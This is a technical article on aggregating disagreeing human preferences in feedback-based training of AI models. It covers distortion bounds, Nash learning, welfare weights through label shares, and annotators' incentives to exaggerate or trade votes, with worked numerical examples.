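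The experiment used 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given the survey answers of real Americans and estimated how likely each person was to prefer one chatbot response to another. Pooled training estimated the direction of the average parameter with an error of about 63 degrees, compared with 41 for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also reduced the share of comparisons on which the trained model disagreed with average utility from about 12% to 8%. It did better than a method that used information about which labels came from the same person to sort people into two, three or five groups. The simulated preferences were not constructed to be symmetric, so the method tolerates some asymmetry, but they may well be less varied than the preferences of the real people.

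Symmetry is a reasonable assumption for tastes such as preferred answer length, where about as many people may fall on each side of the average. It is much less plausible when a response seriously harms a few people and slightly pleases many. In the three-person example, the sign estimator picks B, as pooled training does, because 59% of the labels favour B. Symmetry fails in the cases where a utilitarian would most want to depart from the majority, and anonymous labels on a single comparison can't show whether it holds.

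### What a developer can still guarantee

Even if a method can't find the best response, its worst possible result may be tolerable. Distortion measures this as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the method delivers. For the ratio to make sense, utilities need a meaningful zero, so they again lie between 0 and 1, and β converts them into logistic units. According to Echenique and colleagues, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, proved that, with one choice from each person, no method can have a distortion below

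(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with infinitely many people.

| β | Lower bound on distortion | Highest fraction of the best average utility that any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 76% |
| 5 | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.00 | 20% |

A simple example produces the bound. With β = 5, suppose one person in a hundred values one response at 1 and everyone else values it at 0. That person values each of many other responses at 0, while everyone else values them at 0.004. The many weak preferences balance the one strong preference, so all comparisons split evenly and no method can find the special response except by luck. Its average utility is 0.01, compared with about 0.004 for every other response, a ratio of 2.53.

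Echenique and colleagues report, from the same work, that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion. The method treats the choice of a policy as a game between two players instead of fitting a reward. Each player's payoff is the share of labels that favour its response. The solution is a policy that no other policy beats on average, and it may be a mixture of responses. For the 23 voters, whose majorities form a cycle, it picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11.

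The guarantee follows from the shape of the logistic curve. Let a be a person's utility for the best response and c their utility for a response drawn from the Nash policy. To the right of zero the curve lies above the straight line that joins its values at 0 and β, and to the left it lies above its tangent at zero. For every person, therefore,

s( β(a − c) ) − ½ ≥ ( s(β) − ½ ) a − (β/4) c.

The best response doesn't beat the Nash policy, so the average of the left-hand side can't be positive. The average of a is therefore at most (β/4) / (s(β) − ½) times the average of c, and this factor equals the lower bound. The argument assumes that the developer knows the share for every pair of available responses and applies no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

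Pooled reward training can do much worse if the labelled responses include some that the deployed model can't give. Suppose β = 5 and 98% of the sampled responses come from an older model that always answers Z, which the new model never produces. The new model chooses between X and Y, and there are two equally large groups of people:

| Response | Utility for the first group | Utility for the second group | Average utility | Share of labels against Z |
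|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 28.8% |
| Y | 0 | 0.07 | 0.035 | 29.7% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |

Y does slightly better against Z, so it gets the higher fitted score, and with a weak drift penalty the model chooses it almost every time. X has seven times Y's average utility and would win 67% of the labels in a direct comparison. But the first group likes Z so much that it rejects both X and Y almost every time, so its strong preference for X over Y hardly affects the labels. In examples like this, the worst ratio grows roughly like β·e^(β/2). Nash learning restricted to X and Y would choose X.

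Low distortion does not guarantee that a method does better than a coin flip. In the three-person example, Nash learning always picks B, because most of the labels are for B. If each person's worse option counts as zero, B gives an average utility of 1.33 and A gives 1.67, a ratio of only 1.25. But if welfare is measured relative to a coin flip between A and B, B's average welfare is negative.

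## Which weighted objectives training can reach

Anonymous labels don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose instead that a developer knows everyone's preferences, can collect unlimited labels, and decides what share of the labels on each question each person supplies. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled training can then reach every weighted average of people's parameters, provided the shares may differ between people and between questions. If everyone must supply an equal share, training can match at most one parameter exactly, and this is usually not the equal-weight average. A developer who wants to weight everyone's welfare equally therefore generally has to let some people supply more of the labels on a given question than others.

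### Matching every question at once

Let θ be the parameter the developer wants. A model that uses it picks A with probability s(α · θ). The parameter is *individually recoverable* if, on every question, some set of label weights satisfies

s(α · θ) = λ_1 s(α · θ_1) + … + λ_N s(α · θ_N).

The weights are non-negative and add up to one, and they can differ between questions. The parameter is *anonymously recoverable* if the equation holds on every question with all weights equal to 1/N.

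A parameter that meets either condition leaves no error on any question. The errors therefore balance whatever the mix of questions, and with enough labels training converges to θ. However, labels cannot determine the weight on a feature that never differs between the patients. If both patients have always waited equally long, the weight on waiting can take any value. Below, parameters that give the same answers to every question count as one.

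### Shares that vary by person and question

A parameter is individually recoverable exactly when, on every question, its utility difference α · θ lies between the lowest and highest utility differences in the group. A recoverable parameter's utility difference can't lie outside this range, because an average of probabilities lies between the smallest and largest of them, and s is increasing.

To reach any value inside the range, the developer needs only two labellers per question, the people with the lowest and the highest utility differences. If they pick A with probabilities p_low and p_high, the second person should supply a share of

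( s(α · θ) − p_low ) / ( p_high − p_low )

of the labels, and the first person the rest.

Every weighted average of people's utilities passes this test, because its utility difference on a question is the same weighted average of their individual differences and so can't fall outside their range. Training can therefore reach any welfare weights, from equal weights to all the weight on one person.

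The two kidney respondents illustrate the label weights. In the two kinds of case described earlier, the first respondent's utility differences are +1.4 and −0.2, and the second's are −0.8 and −1.6. The last column of the table gives average welfare if the two kinds of case are equally common and the model answers with its fitted probabilities. The utilitarian benchmark is 0.3.

| First respondent's share of the labels (first kind, second kind) | Fitted weight on a year of life | Fitted weight on a year of waiting | Average welfare |
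|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0.129 | 0.660 | 0.094 |
| 54%, 43% | 0.150 | 0.750 | 0.106 |
| 100%, 100% | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.068 |
| 0%, 0% | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.121 |
| 100%, 0% | 0.375 | 1.550 | 0.195 |
| 0%, 100% | −0.075 | −0.050 | −0.006 |

The second row reproduces the equal-weight average. The first respondent must supply slightly more than half of the labels in one kind of case and slightly less than half in the other.

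The last two rows are not weighted averages of the respondents' parameters. In the last row, both respondents answer honestly, yet the trained model puts a negative value on years of life and on years of waiting. This happens because each respondent labels only the kind of case in which their preference for or against A is weaker. On the training questions, a recoverable parameter can't oppose a preference that everyone shares, because it stays within the range of their preferences, but on new questions it can. For example, if two patients have waited equally long and one would gain more years of life, both respondents favour that patient but this model favours the other.

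A developer gains more power by controlling who labels what than by controlling the welfare weights. A model that matches every pooled share must be individually recoverable, but this guarantees only that its answers to the training questions stay within the range of people's answers. It does not show that the model maximises any weighted sum that people would recognise.

### Equal shares

With equal label weights the developer has nothing left to choose. The pooled share μ on each question is the plain average of people's probabilities, and an exact match requires

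α · θ = log( μ / (1 − μ) )

on every question. The population fixes the right-hand side, so this is a list of linear equations, one per question, with one unknown per feature. If two parameters both satisfy the list, they have the same utility difference on every question and so count as one. If the equations conflict, no parameter satisfies them. Hence at most one parameter is anonymously recoverable.

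A smaller example with one feature shows how the equations conflict. One person is indifferent to the feature (θ = 0) and the other has θ = 2, so the equal-weight average is 1. One question has one unit of the feature at stake and another has two.

- On the smaller question the two people pick A 50% and 88.1% of the time. The average is 69.0%, which implies θ = 0.80.
- On the larger question they pick A 50% and 98.2% of the time. The average is 74.1%, which implies a utility difference of 1.05, or θ = 0.53.

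No single θ matches both questions, so no parameter is anonymously recoverable. To match the target of θ = 1, the second person must supply 60.7% of the labels on the smaller question and 79.0% on the larger one. The larger question needs a more unequal split because more of the second person's preference falls on the flat part of the logistic curve.

The conflict arises only because the probability of picking A is a curved function of the utility difference. If the function were a straight line, the average probability would depend only on the average utility difference, and equal label weights would always produce equal welfare weights. *Distortion of AI Alignment* makes a similar point with a model by Caragiannis and Procaccia, in which each person votes for an option with probability equal to their utility for it. The vote totals are then unbiased estimates of total utility, even if we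 don't know who voted for what.

An exact solution exists when all members of a group have the same parameter. One also exists when every member has an exact opposite in the group, because each pair's probabilities average to one half on every question and θ = 0 matches those averages. The list of questions can also be short enough that the equations can't conflict, as in the kidney example, which has two features and two kinds of case. Aiyer and Shao report that Pukdee and colleagues (2026) give precise conditions under which the labels of people who disagree fit a single logistic model. With 15 features and thousands of different questions, an exact match would be a coincidence.

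Even an exact match need not give equal welfare weights. The first row of the kidney table is an exact solution, and it equals the weighted average with welfare weights of 48% and 52%, scaled down by 13%. These weights are very close to equal because the respondents' preferences are fairly mild.

The same results hold for impacts, since a model's parameter affects its impact only through its answers. Individual label weights can produce the impact of every weighted average, while equal label weights can produce at most one impact with an exact match. The equal shares cause this restriction, not the anonymity axiom, which allows unequal label weights that depend on people's preferences.

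### One fixed share per person

A developer might prefer a case between these two, where shares differ between people but each person's share stays the same on every question. This is roughly what happens when annotators label different numbers of randomly assigned comparisons.

If training and use have the same mix of questions, the trained model's impact is the weighted average of individual impacts described earlier. This differs from the impact of the weighted average parameter because impact is not linear in θ.

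In the kidney example, a model trained only on the first respondent has an impact of 1.71 years of life and −0.25 years of waiting, and one trained only on the second has an impact of −1.80 and 0.52. Fixed shares can reach only the points on the line between these two impacts. The average parameter has an impact of 0.02 years of life and 0.14 years of waiting, but at 0.02 years of life, the line gives only 0.12 years of waiting. So no pair of fixed shares makes the model behave like the average parameter.

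When there are many more people than features, the individual impacts usually surround a solid region instead of lying on a line. The impact of the average parameter may well fall inside that region, and if it does, some set of fixed shares reproduces that impact. The model's errors then cancel out across questions, although some error remains on each one.

If the developer sets fixed shares to maximise average welfare, the best policy (barring ties) is to collect all the labels from one person. Average welfare is a linear function of impact, and fixed shares produce averages of individual impacts, so no set of shares can do better than the best single person. In the kidney example that person is the second respondent, whose labels alone give average welfare of 0.121, compared with 0.094 under equal shares. The second respondent's firmer choices make the model less uncertain on the cases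 that matter most, although their values are no closer to the average than the first respondent's.

### The fit still moves with the questions

It is tempting to read the result about equal shares as showing that anonymous training leads to one place and the developer can do nothing about it. But the result concerns exact matches, and training produces a parameter whether or not an exact match exists. When none exists, the parameter depends on how often each question appears. The table shows this for the two people with parameters of 0 and 2:

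| Share of questions that are the smaller one | Fitted θ with equal shares | Fixed share for the second person that gives θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 60.7% |
| 90% | 0.73 | 64.7% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 73.8% |
| 10% | 0.53 | 78.2% |
| 0% | 0.53 | 79.0% |

The two people's preferences are the same in every row. With equal shares, the fit ranges from 0.53 to 0.80. With a fixed unequal share it can reach 1, but the right share depends on the mix of questions. In the middle row, the model reaches the target even though its choices don't match the label proportions on either question. On the smaller question, 78.1% of the labels favour A and the model picks A 73.1% of the time. On the larger one, 85.6% of the labels favour A and the model picks A 88.1% of the time.

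This dependence also occurs in ordinary regression. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) proved in *Models as Approximations II* that a parameter fitted by balancing errors is independent of the mix of inputs if and only if one value balances the errors on every input separately. For pooled training, this means that changing the question mix leaves the fit unchanged if and only if an exact solution exists.

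Their proof suggests a test that works even on anonymous data. A developer can refit the model several times, giving more weight to a different kind of question each time, and check whether the parameters change more than chance would explain. When Buja and colleagues analyzed counts of homeless people in Los Angeles census tracts, the coefficient for the share of minority residents changed sign. A larger share went with lower counts where the share was small and with higher counts where it was large. A preference model whose parameters change like this doesn't describe one representative person, although the test can't distinguish disagreement between people from utilities that are nonlinear in the features.

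Stability is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out that almost any model looks correct over a narrow enough range of inputs. If the two questions had 1 and 1.1 units at stake, equal shares would imply θ = 0.80 and θ = 0.77. These values are close enough that a developer would probably see no problem, though both are well below the average of 1.

Treating the list of questions as fixed is a substantive assumption, because a developer can sometimes choose different ones. If the developer asked only about differences of 0.1 units, equal shares would give θ = 0.998, almost exactly the average, because the logistic curve is nearly straight over such small differences. But the labels would be close to coin flips, and the developer would need about 86 times as many as with one-unit questions to estimate θ equally precisely. Many options also can't be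 varied in such small steps. For example, it is hard to write two answers to a question about abortion that differ by a tenth of a unit in one respect and not at all in any other.

Pooled training with equal shares aims at a weighted sum for one family of question mixes, those in which feature differences are normally distributed with mean zero. Aouad and colleagues showed that consistent choosers get less weight in this case. Each person's weight is proportional to the average slope of the logistic curve at their utility differences. If one person's utility differences have a standard deviation of 1 and another's have a standard deviation of 5, the second person gets about 36% as much weight as the first. So equal label weights reach an objective that a developer could have chosen deliberately, but it seems unlikely that anyone would have chosen those weights.

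### Knowing enough to set the weights

The result about individual label weights is circular as a method for choosing those weights. To find the right shares for a question, the developer must know the target probability s(α · θ_w), which requires already knowing θ_w, the weighted average of everyone's parameters. A developer who knows θ_w can use it as the reward or generate artificial labels from it. Collecting real labels in unequal proportions would add work and noise for no benefit. A penalty on large parameters would make the outcome even worse, because it shifts the trained model's impact away from what the label weights were meant to produce.

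The result shows that the ordinary loss can lead a single model to every compromise that a weighted sum describes. The obstacle is that ordinary pooled data lack the information about individuals that the developer would need to choose the shares.

Getting that information is harder than the theorem suggests, because the proof assumes everyone's parameter is known. With only a few labels per person, individual estimates are very noisy. Averaging over many people cancels some of this noise, but not the bias from a penalty on large parameters. That bias reduces the influence of people who answered fewer questions.

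Knowing who gave each label is useful only if each person or group gives enough labels. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) compares three methods in simulated robot-control tasks: pooled training, separate training for each user, and sorting users into small groups with similar preferences. When feedback was sparse, grouping could achieve higher welfare than separate training, even if the feedback was also noisy. Grouping also tended to beat pooled training. The study lets different users have different policies, so it doesn't test a single compromise model, but estimating each person's preferences is just as difficult in both cases. The experiment by Aouad and colleagues did aim at a single average. In that experiment, sorting people into two groups improved on pooled training, but three or five groups gave worse results than two.

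Repeated comparisons make label weights unnecessary. Aiyer and Shao analyse estimators that correct each person's answers for the logistic curve before averaging them. Everyone can therefore have the same number of labels and the same welfare weight. Pooled training averages the answers first, after which they can't be corrected for each person separately.

### How much welfare equal shares cost

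Wojtowicz and colleagues define the welfare gap from anonymity as the utilitarian benchmark minus the welfare of the anonymously recoverable model, if there is one. The three-person example, with utility differences of −2, −2 and +5, has one question and one feature, so an exact solution exists. That model picks A 41.1% of the time and gives average welfare of about −0.03. The benchmark is about +0.17, and the gap is 0.196.

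Anonymity explains only part of this gap. The benchmark model always picks A, whereas the pooled model chooses at random between A and B. The hesitant model described earlier also chooses at random, even though it has exactly the right parameter, and its average welfare is 0.028. Hesitation, which is unrelated to the label weights, therefore accounts for 0.139 of the gap. The remaining 0.057 comes from training with equal shares instead of the shares that give the average parameter.

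These proportions depend on how the developer deploys the model. If reinforcement learning with a weak penalty makes the model always give the higher-scoring answer, the model with the average parameter reaches the benchmark of 0.167 and the pooled model falls to −0.167. The pooled model's loss of 0.333 then comes entirely from equal shares, with none from hesitation.

In the kidney example, by contrast, the gap disappears if both models always give the higher-scoring answer, because both then choose A in the first kind of case and B in the second. When they answer with their fitted probabilities, the gap is 0.206, of which 0.194 comes from hesitation and 0.012 from equal shares. Equal shares therefore do little harm when they only make a model more hesitant, since a developer can correct that later, but they do a lot of harm when they make it favour the wrong option, and greater decisiveness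 then makes matters worse.

Comparing equal shares with the average parameter is fairer than comparing them with the best possible label weights, because it changes how much each person counts without also relying on one person's decisiveness. The comparison with the best label weights gives the larger figure of 0.196, which is nearly the whole gap. Under those weights, the third person would supply every label, and the model would pick A 99.3% of the time and deliver average welfare of 0.164, almost the full benchmark. This works because the third person is decisive and happens to favour the right option, and the other two people have no influence.

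### What one more label does

A developer who can't compute the ideal shares could try to improve the existing ones gradually. The useful quantity is the effect on average welfare of moving a little label weight from the whole dataset to one source, meaning one person's labels on one question. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive it as

( s(α · θ_n) − s(α · θ) ) × (α · η),

where θ is the current pooled fit and η is a vector that is the same for every source. The first factor is the gap, mentioned earlier, between this person's probability of picking A and the model's. The second is how much average welfare rises when training pushes the model towards A on this question.

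In general, the vector η combines how strongly the parameter responds to new labels with how strongly the model's impact responds to the parameter. If training and use have the same mix of questions, these two responses cancel and η equals θ_w. The second factor is then the weighted sum of people's utility differences. Extra labels raise average welfare if they push the model towards the option that this sum favours, and lower it if they push the other way.

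In the three-person example, the weighted sum favours A by 1/3. The effects are −0.097 for each of the first two people and +0.194 for the third. Moving 1% of the label weight to the third person would therefore raise average welfare by about 0.0019. It would lower the welfare of each of the others by about 0.012 and raise the third person's by 0.029.

The three effects add up to zero, and this is no accident. Training stops when the first factor times α averages to zero over all the labels. Multiplying that average by η gives the average effect, which must therefore be zero too. The cancellation can happen across questions as well as people. In the example with parameters of 0 and 2, with equal shares and both questions equally common, the effects are:

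| Source of the labels | Person's probability of A minus the model's | Weighted sum in favour of A | Effect on average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, smaller question | −0.143 | 1 | −0.143 |
| Second person, smaller question | +0.238 | 1 | +0.238 |
| First person, larger question | −0.265 | 2 | −0.529 |
| Second person, larger question | +0.217 | 2 | +0.435 |

On the smaller question the two effects add up to about +0.09, and on the larger one to about −0.09.

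Pooled training guarantees only this average condition. Label weights that maximised welfare would also meet a stricter condition, that every source in use has zero effect. Otherwise, the developer could increase welfare by moving weight from a source with a lower effect to one with a higher effect.

The stricter condition is not a good test of whether people count equally. In the example above, label weights of 60.7% and 79.0% reproduce the equal-weight average exactly, yet the effects are still −0.23 and +0.15 on the smaller question and −0.76 and +0.20 on the larger one. More labels from the second person would raise welfare by making the model less uncertain. If the mix of questions stays fixed, welfare is highest when all the label weight on each question goes to the person most likely to pick the option that the weighted sum favours. In the kidney table, this is the row with average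 welfare of 0.195. Its model treats a year of waiting as worth 4.1 years of life, although the average parameter implies 5.0, so it would give the wrong answer to some new cases between those two values.

Label weights can also meet the stricter condition and still be poor, because the condition covers only people who already supply labels. If the first of the three people supplied every label, the model would match that person exactly and the only effect in the dataset would be zero. But average welfare would be −0.127, and moving weight to the third person, who supplies no labels, would have an effect of +0.29.

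## Why intensity invites exaggeration

The label weights that maximize average welfare depend on how strongly people feel, and a developer can learn that only from people who have a stake in the result. Suppose the developer asks the three people for their utility differences and adds up the answers. Honest answers of −2, −2 and +5 give +1, so A wins. If the first person says −4 instead, the sum is −1 and B wins. The first person's welfare rises from −1 to +1, and the third person's falls from +2.5 to −2.5. The third person can respond by claiming +8, and the rule sets no limit on further exaggeration. If the developer caps the answers at 5 in either direction, everyone does best by answering 5 or −5, depending on which option they prefer, and the sum becomes a majority vote.

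The incentive to exaggerate is the best argument for counting only which side people take. Someone who prefers B gains nothing by voting for A, so a vote between two options gets honest answers even from selfish people who understand the rule. Adding up reported intensities gives the most influence to whoever is most willing to exaggerate. Even a utilitarian might therefore prefer to count sides, because the sum of people's actual utilities isn't available.

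### What a person gains by overstating

Pooled training never asks for a number, but it treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences, and people can exploit that. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this for the case in which each person n supplies the same share λ_n of the labels on every question, and training and use have the same mix of questions. The trained model's impact is then the weighted average of individual impacts described earlier, so person n's labels affect their own welfare only through one term, λ_n θ_n · ψ(reported parameter). If they answer as though their parameter were νθ_n instead of θ_n, this term grows with ν at the rate

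λ_n × average of (α · θ_n)² × s′(ν α · θ_n),

where s′ is the slope of the logistic curve. The slope is always positive and the square is never negative, so a larger ν always helps anyone who isn't indifferent on every question. No report is the best one, because a slightly bigger exaggeration always does slightly better.

The table shows the effect on the three people, with equal label weights and a model that answers with its fitted probabilities.

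| Behaviour | Share for A | First person's welfare | Second person's welfare | Third person's welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 41.1% | +0.18 | +0.18 | −0.45 | −0.030 |
| First person reports −4 | 37.7% | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.62 | −0.041 |
| Third person reports +10 | 41.3% | +0.17 | +0.17 | −0.44 | −0.029 |
| Everyone always picks their favourite | 33.3% | +0.33 | +0.33 | −0.83 | −0.056 |

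People with mild preferences have the most to gain from exaggerating. Either of the first two people can lower A's share by 4 percentage points by never picking it, while the third person, who cares most, can raise it by only 0.2 points.

To report −4, the first person only has to pick A 2% of the time instead of 12%. They can exaggerate while still favoring the option they truly prefer, just by choosing it more consistently. This makes exaggeration hard to define, let alone detect. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines misreporting as a change in a person's choice probabilities, not in individual labels, because a changed label could be either manipulation or the correction of a slip. Developers have the same difficulty, since an annotator who checks every answer twice may produce the same labels as one who exaggerates.

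Exaggeration can sometimes raise average welfare. If both kidney respondents always picked their favourite patient, average welfare would rise from 0.094 to 0.225, because the main fault of the model fitted to their honest answers was that it didn't favour any patient strongly enough.

### Votes on each question

Once everyone always picks their favourite, labels no longer contain information about intensity. The pooled share for A is the weighted share of people who favour it, so pooled training amounts to a vote on each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a vote is strategyproof if an extra vote for A never lowers the probability of A. A person's welfare is a sum over questions, and on each question they control only their own vote. Voting for the option they prefer can't hurt them on that question, whatever other people do, so voting honestly on every question is best overall.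 The proof doesn't require the probability of A to equal its vote share, so it also covers majority and two-thirds rules.

If each person's label weight is the same on every question, the vote is a random dictatorship. Real labels come close to such a vote when people have firm preferences. On a single question, the honest pooled share differs from the vote share by at most the weighted average of exp(−|u|), where u is a person's utility difference between the two options. Doubling the three people's utility differences lowers A's share from 41.1% to 34.5%, close to the limit of one third.

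Strategyproofness is a reason to ignore intensity, but not a reason to count everyone equally. If the third person supplies 60% of the labels on every question and the other two supply 20% each, nobody can gain by voting dishonestly, and average welfare is +0.03 instead of −0.06. The weights only have to be fixed before people report. The label shares that reproduce the equal-weight average break this condition, because they give more labels to whoever appears to feel more strongly. A welfare floor that gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it also breaks the condition, since people can then gain by pretending to be worse off.

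The result is also limited to models that choose between two given options according to their fitted probabilities. If a developer instead makes the model always choose the higher-scoring option, a false label on one question can change the model's answer to another, because both answers depend on the same parameters.

Even when labels record only which response people prefer, and not how strongly, people can manipulate a model that picks the best of three or more responses by misreporting their rankings. Among the 23 voters in the earlier example, C wins the Borda count by 25 points to B's 24. Nine voters rank B first, C second and A last. If two of them falsely say that they prefer A to C, C drops to 23 points and B wins. If all nine do it, A, their least preferred option, wins with 29 points. As one defence, An and Du list rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda, such as those that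 always elect the option that beats every other by majority, if there is one.

### Whether a strategyproof rule can use intensity at all

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favourite outcome from a menu that their own report can't change. On a single question with two options, A and B, the menu is a list of probabilities of choosing A. Anyone who favours A wants the highest probability on their list, however much they care, so the intensity of their preference can't affect the result.

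With several questions, a rule can let people give up influence on one question for more influence on another. Suppose there are two questions and n people, and each person has one vote to use on either question. The probability of choosing A on each question starts at one half, and each vote for or against A moves it up or down by 1/(2n). A vote has the same effect whatever others do, so people do best by voting honestly on the question they care about more. This rule uses relative intensity without rewarding exaggeration, but it leaves some questions partly to chance even when everyone agrees. Nobody has found an explicit description of all strategyproof rules for lotteries, so better ones may exist. The argument for counting only which side people take, and not how strongly they feel, is therefore conclusive for a single question but weaker for a model that answers thousands.

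### The price of ignoring intensity

In the three-person example, the utilitarian benchmark is 1/6. A random dictatorship with equal weights picks A a third of the time, which gives average welfare of 1/3 × (1/3 − 1/2) = −1/18. Majority rule always picks B, which gives −1/6. Both rules are strategyproof, but they do worse than a coin flip. In the kidney example, where the two respondents agree about the second kind of case, the random dictatorship reaches 0.225 out of a possible 0.3.

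A random dictatorship can do arbitrarily badly relative to the benchmark. To prove this, Wojtowicz and colleagues construct a population whose preferences about one matter are strong enough to decide everyone's vote but cancel out in the weighted sum. Everyone also slightly prefers the same outcome on a second matter. The sum therefore depends only on the second matter, but the votes hardly reflect it.

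An example with two people illustrates this. The first puts weights of 1 and 0.1 on two features, and the second puts −1 and 0.1. Option A always has one more unit of the first feature than option B. It has one more unit of the second feature in half of the questions and one less in the other half. The first person always votes for A and the second always votes for B, so A has the same chance of winning on both kinds of question, whatever the label weights are. A's average utility is 0.1 higher than B's when A has more of the second feature and 0.1 lower when it has less. These gains and losses cancel, so the random dictatorship has an average gain of zero, while the benchmark is 0.05.

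The loss in this example is small compared with what each person has at stake. Cases in which a few people have very strong preferences are more worrying. If one person in a hundred values A over B by 500 units and the other 99 value B over A by 1 unit, the benchmark is +2.0 and the random dictatorship scores −2.0.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss that depends on how much people differ. By a person's own values, their favourite model is at least as good as the utilitarian one. By the average values, it can be worse only to the extent that the two sets of values differ. The loss is therefore at most the diameter of the feasible set of impacts times the weighted average distance between people's parameters and θ_w. If everyone has the same parameter, there is no loss. The bound is too loose to estimate the loss, though, because it gives 3.1 for the three people,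 whose actual loss is 0.22, and 2.1 for the kidney respondents, whose loss is 0.075. (On four real datasets, the researchers found that the loss was limited.)

### A median instead of an average

Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that estimate each person's preferences from noisy labels and then choose the best policy for the group. They show that people can manipulate existing methods of this kind by misreporting their preferences. In one example, the first person values only the first feature of a response, and the second person values only the second feature. Response A offers half a unit of each feature, while B offers three quarters of a unit of the first feature and none of the second. Honest reports give A a total of 1 and B a total of 0.75, so A wins and the first person gets 0.5. If the first person pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first,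 A's reported total falls to 0.5. B then wins, and the first person gets 0.75. A similar lie works against a method that maximises the welfare of the worst-off person, because it makes the liar look worse off.

One liar can greatly reduce total welfare. Suppose 99 people each value A at 1 and B at 0, while the hundredth values A at 0 and B at 0.01. If reports can go up to 100 and the hundredth person claims to value B at 100, B wins by 100 to 99 and total welfare falls from 99 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the general version by having the liar claim to value a feature that B has in abundance but that nobody cares about.

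They also prove that every strategyproof method delivers, in the worst case, only 1/k of the best total welfare, where k is the number of people. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries, by which a strategyproof voting rule over three or more options can only mix dictatorships with choices between two fixed options. Suppose each of k people has a different favourite, worth 1 to them, but all share a second choice worth almost 1 and value everything else at almost nothing. The shared second choice gives a total of nearly k, while a dictator's favourite gives about 1. The shared choice can be any item on a long list, so a rule limited to fixed pairs will usually miss it.

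This is consistent with the result about voting on each question, where voters choose between only two options at a time, and with the unlimited loss of random dictatorship. If no utility is negative, an equal-weight random dictatorship delivers at least 1/k of the best total, because each of the k people gets their favourite with probability 1/k. The loss is unlimited only when welfare is measured against a coin flip, so that one person's gains can cancel another's losses.

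To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and accept approximate strategyproofness. Their method fits each person's parameter separately, which requires linked data, and puts a margin of error around each estimate. It then takes the median of each feature's weight across people and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over all the medians possible within those margins. A median is hard to manipulate because someone above it can't raise it by claiming a larger number.

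The added assumption is that a policy can deliver any combination of feature totals within fixed limits, so more of one feature never means less of another. Each feature's total then depends only on whether its median weight is positive or negative, and overstating a weight achieves nothing. The kidney example violates this assumption because a model that saves more years of life must sometimes pass over patients who have waited longer. Suppose a third respondent, with weights of 0.3 on a year of life and 1.3 on a year of waiting, joins the first two. The medians are 0.2 and 1, and the best model picks A in the first kind of case and B in the second. If the second respondent claims a weight of 2 on waiting instead of 1, the median weight on waiting rises to 1.3 and the model picks B in both kinds of case, which raises the second respondent's welfare from 0.2 to 0.6.

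When the assumption holds, the most anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per person, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The constant in this bound can be large, since it includes a factor of about 150 if utilities can reach 5. The result also requires the labelled comparisons to cover every policy that could result, not just the best one. Some incentive to exaggerate remains because the estimates are noisy, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that exaggerating in the right direction doesn't weaken their guarantee on welfare.

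Under that guarantee, the loss of average welfare approaches zero as the numbers of people and labels grow. Part of the bound grows with k/√n, so doubling the number of people requires four times as many labels from each to keep that part from growing. The other part requires the median to approach the average as more people join. The proof includes the claim that this happens for any distribution without heavy tails, but that appears to be a mistake. If two thirds of people have a parameter of −2 and one third have +5, the median stays near −2 and the average near +1/3, however many people take part. With one feature, the method is a majority vote on the direction, and it scores −1/6 on the three people. It seems useful when preferences are roughly symmetric, but it misses the utilitarian optimum when intensity matters most.

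### How likely people are to exaggerate

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), like several other papers, warns that workers may misreport to gain influence or payment, and cites earlier studies for this claim. Kleine Buening et al. and Wojtowicz et al. prove that the incentive exists but don't test whether real people act on it.

Paid annotators have very little incentive to steer a model. Someone with a typical utility difference of 1.4 between two chat responses picks the one they like less about 20% of the time. If they supply 0.9% of the labels, the average in Anthropic's HH dataset, they can raise their preferred option's pooled share by less than 0.2 percentage points by always choosing it. In Community Alignment, the shift would be under 0.01 points. Most annotators probably care more about finishing quickly and passing quality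 checks. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists the usual controls as contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers. These controls aren't feasible for anonymous users who rate a model's answers while using it.

Ordinary inconsistency may damage paid labels more than strategic answering does. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. A filter like this wouldn't catch people who exaggerate, since they give very consistent answers.

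Public consultations are more exposed to exaggeration. Participants care about the result, the organisers may have to publish the rule for combining responses, and campaign groups can tell supporters how to answer. Suppose a tenth of participants slightly favour B, with a utility difference of 1.4, and a campaign persuades all of them never to pick A. A's share drops by 2 points, so if it started at 51%, it now loses if the model always gives the higher-scoring answer. Counting only which answer each participant favours would remove the advantage of exaggerating, but people could still gain influence by using several accounts.

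Groups can also trade votes. Suppose one person has utility differences (A minus B) of +5 and −1 on two questions, and another has −1 and +5. If both vote honestly under a random dictatorship, each question is a coin toss. If they agree to vote for A on both questions, each gains an average of 1 per question over the coin toss. Trading makes the vote reflect intensity again, but it benefits people organised enough to make a deal, sometimes at the expense of everyone else.

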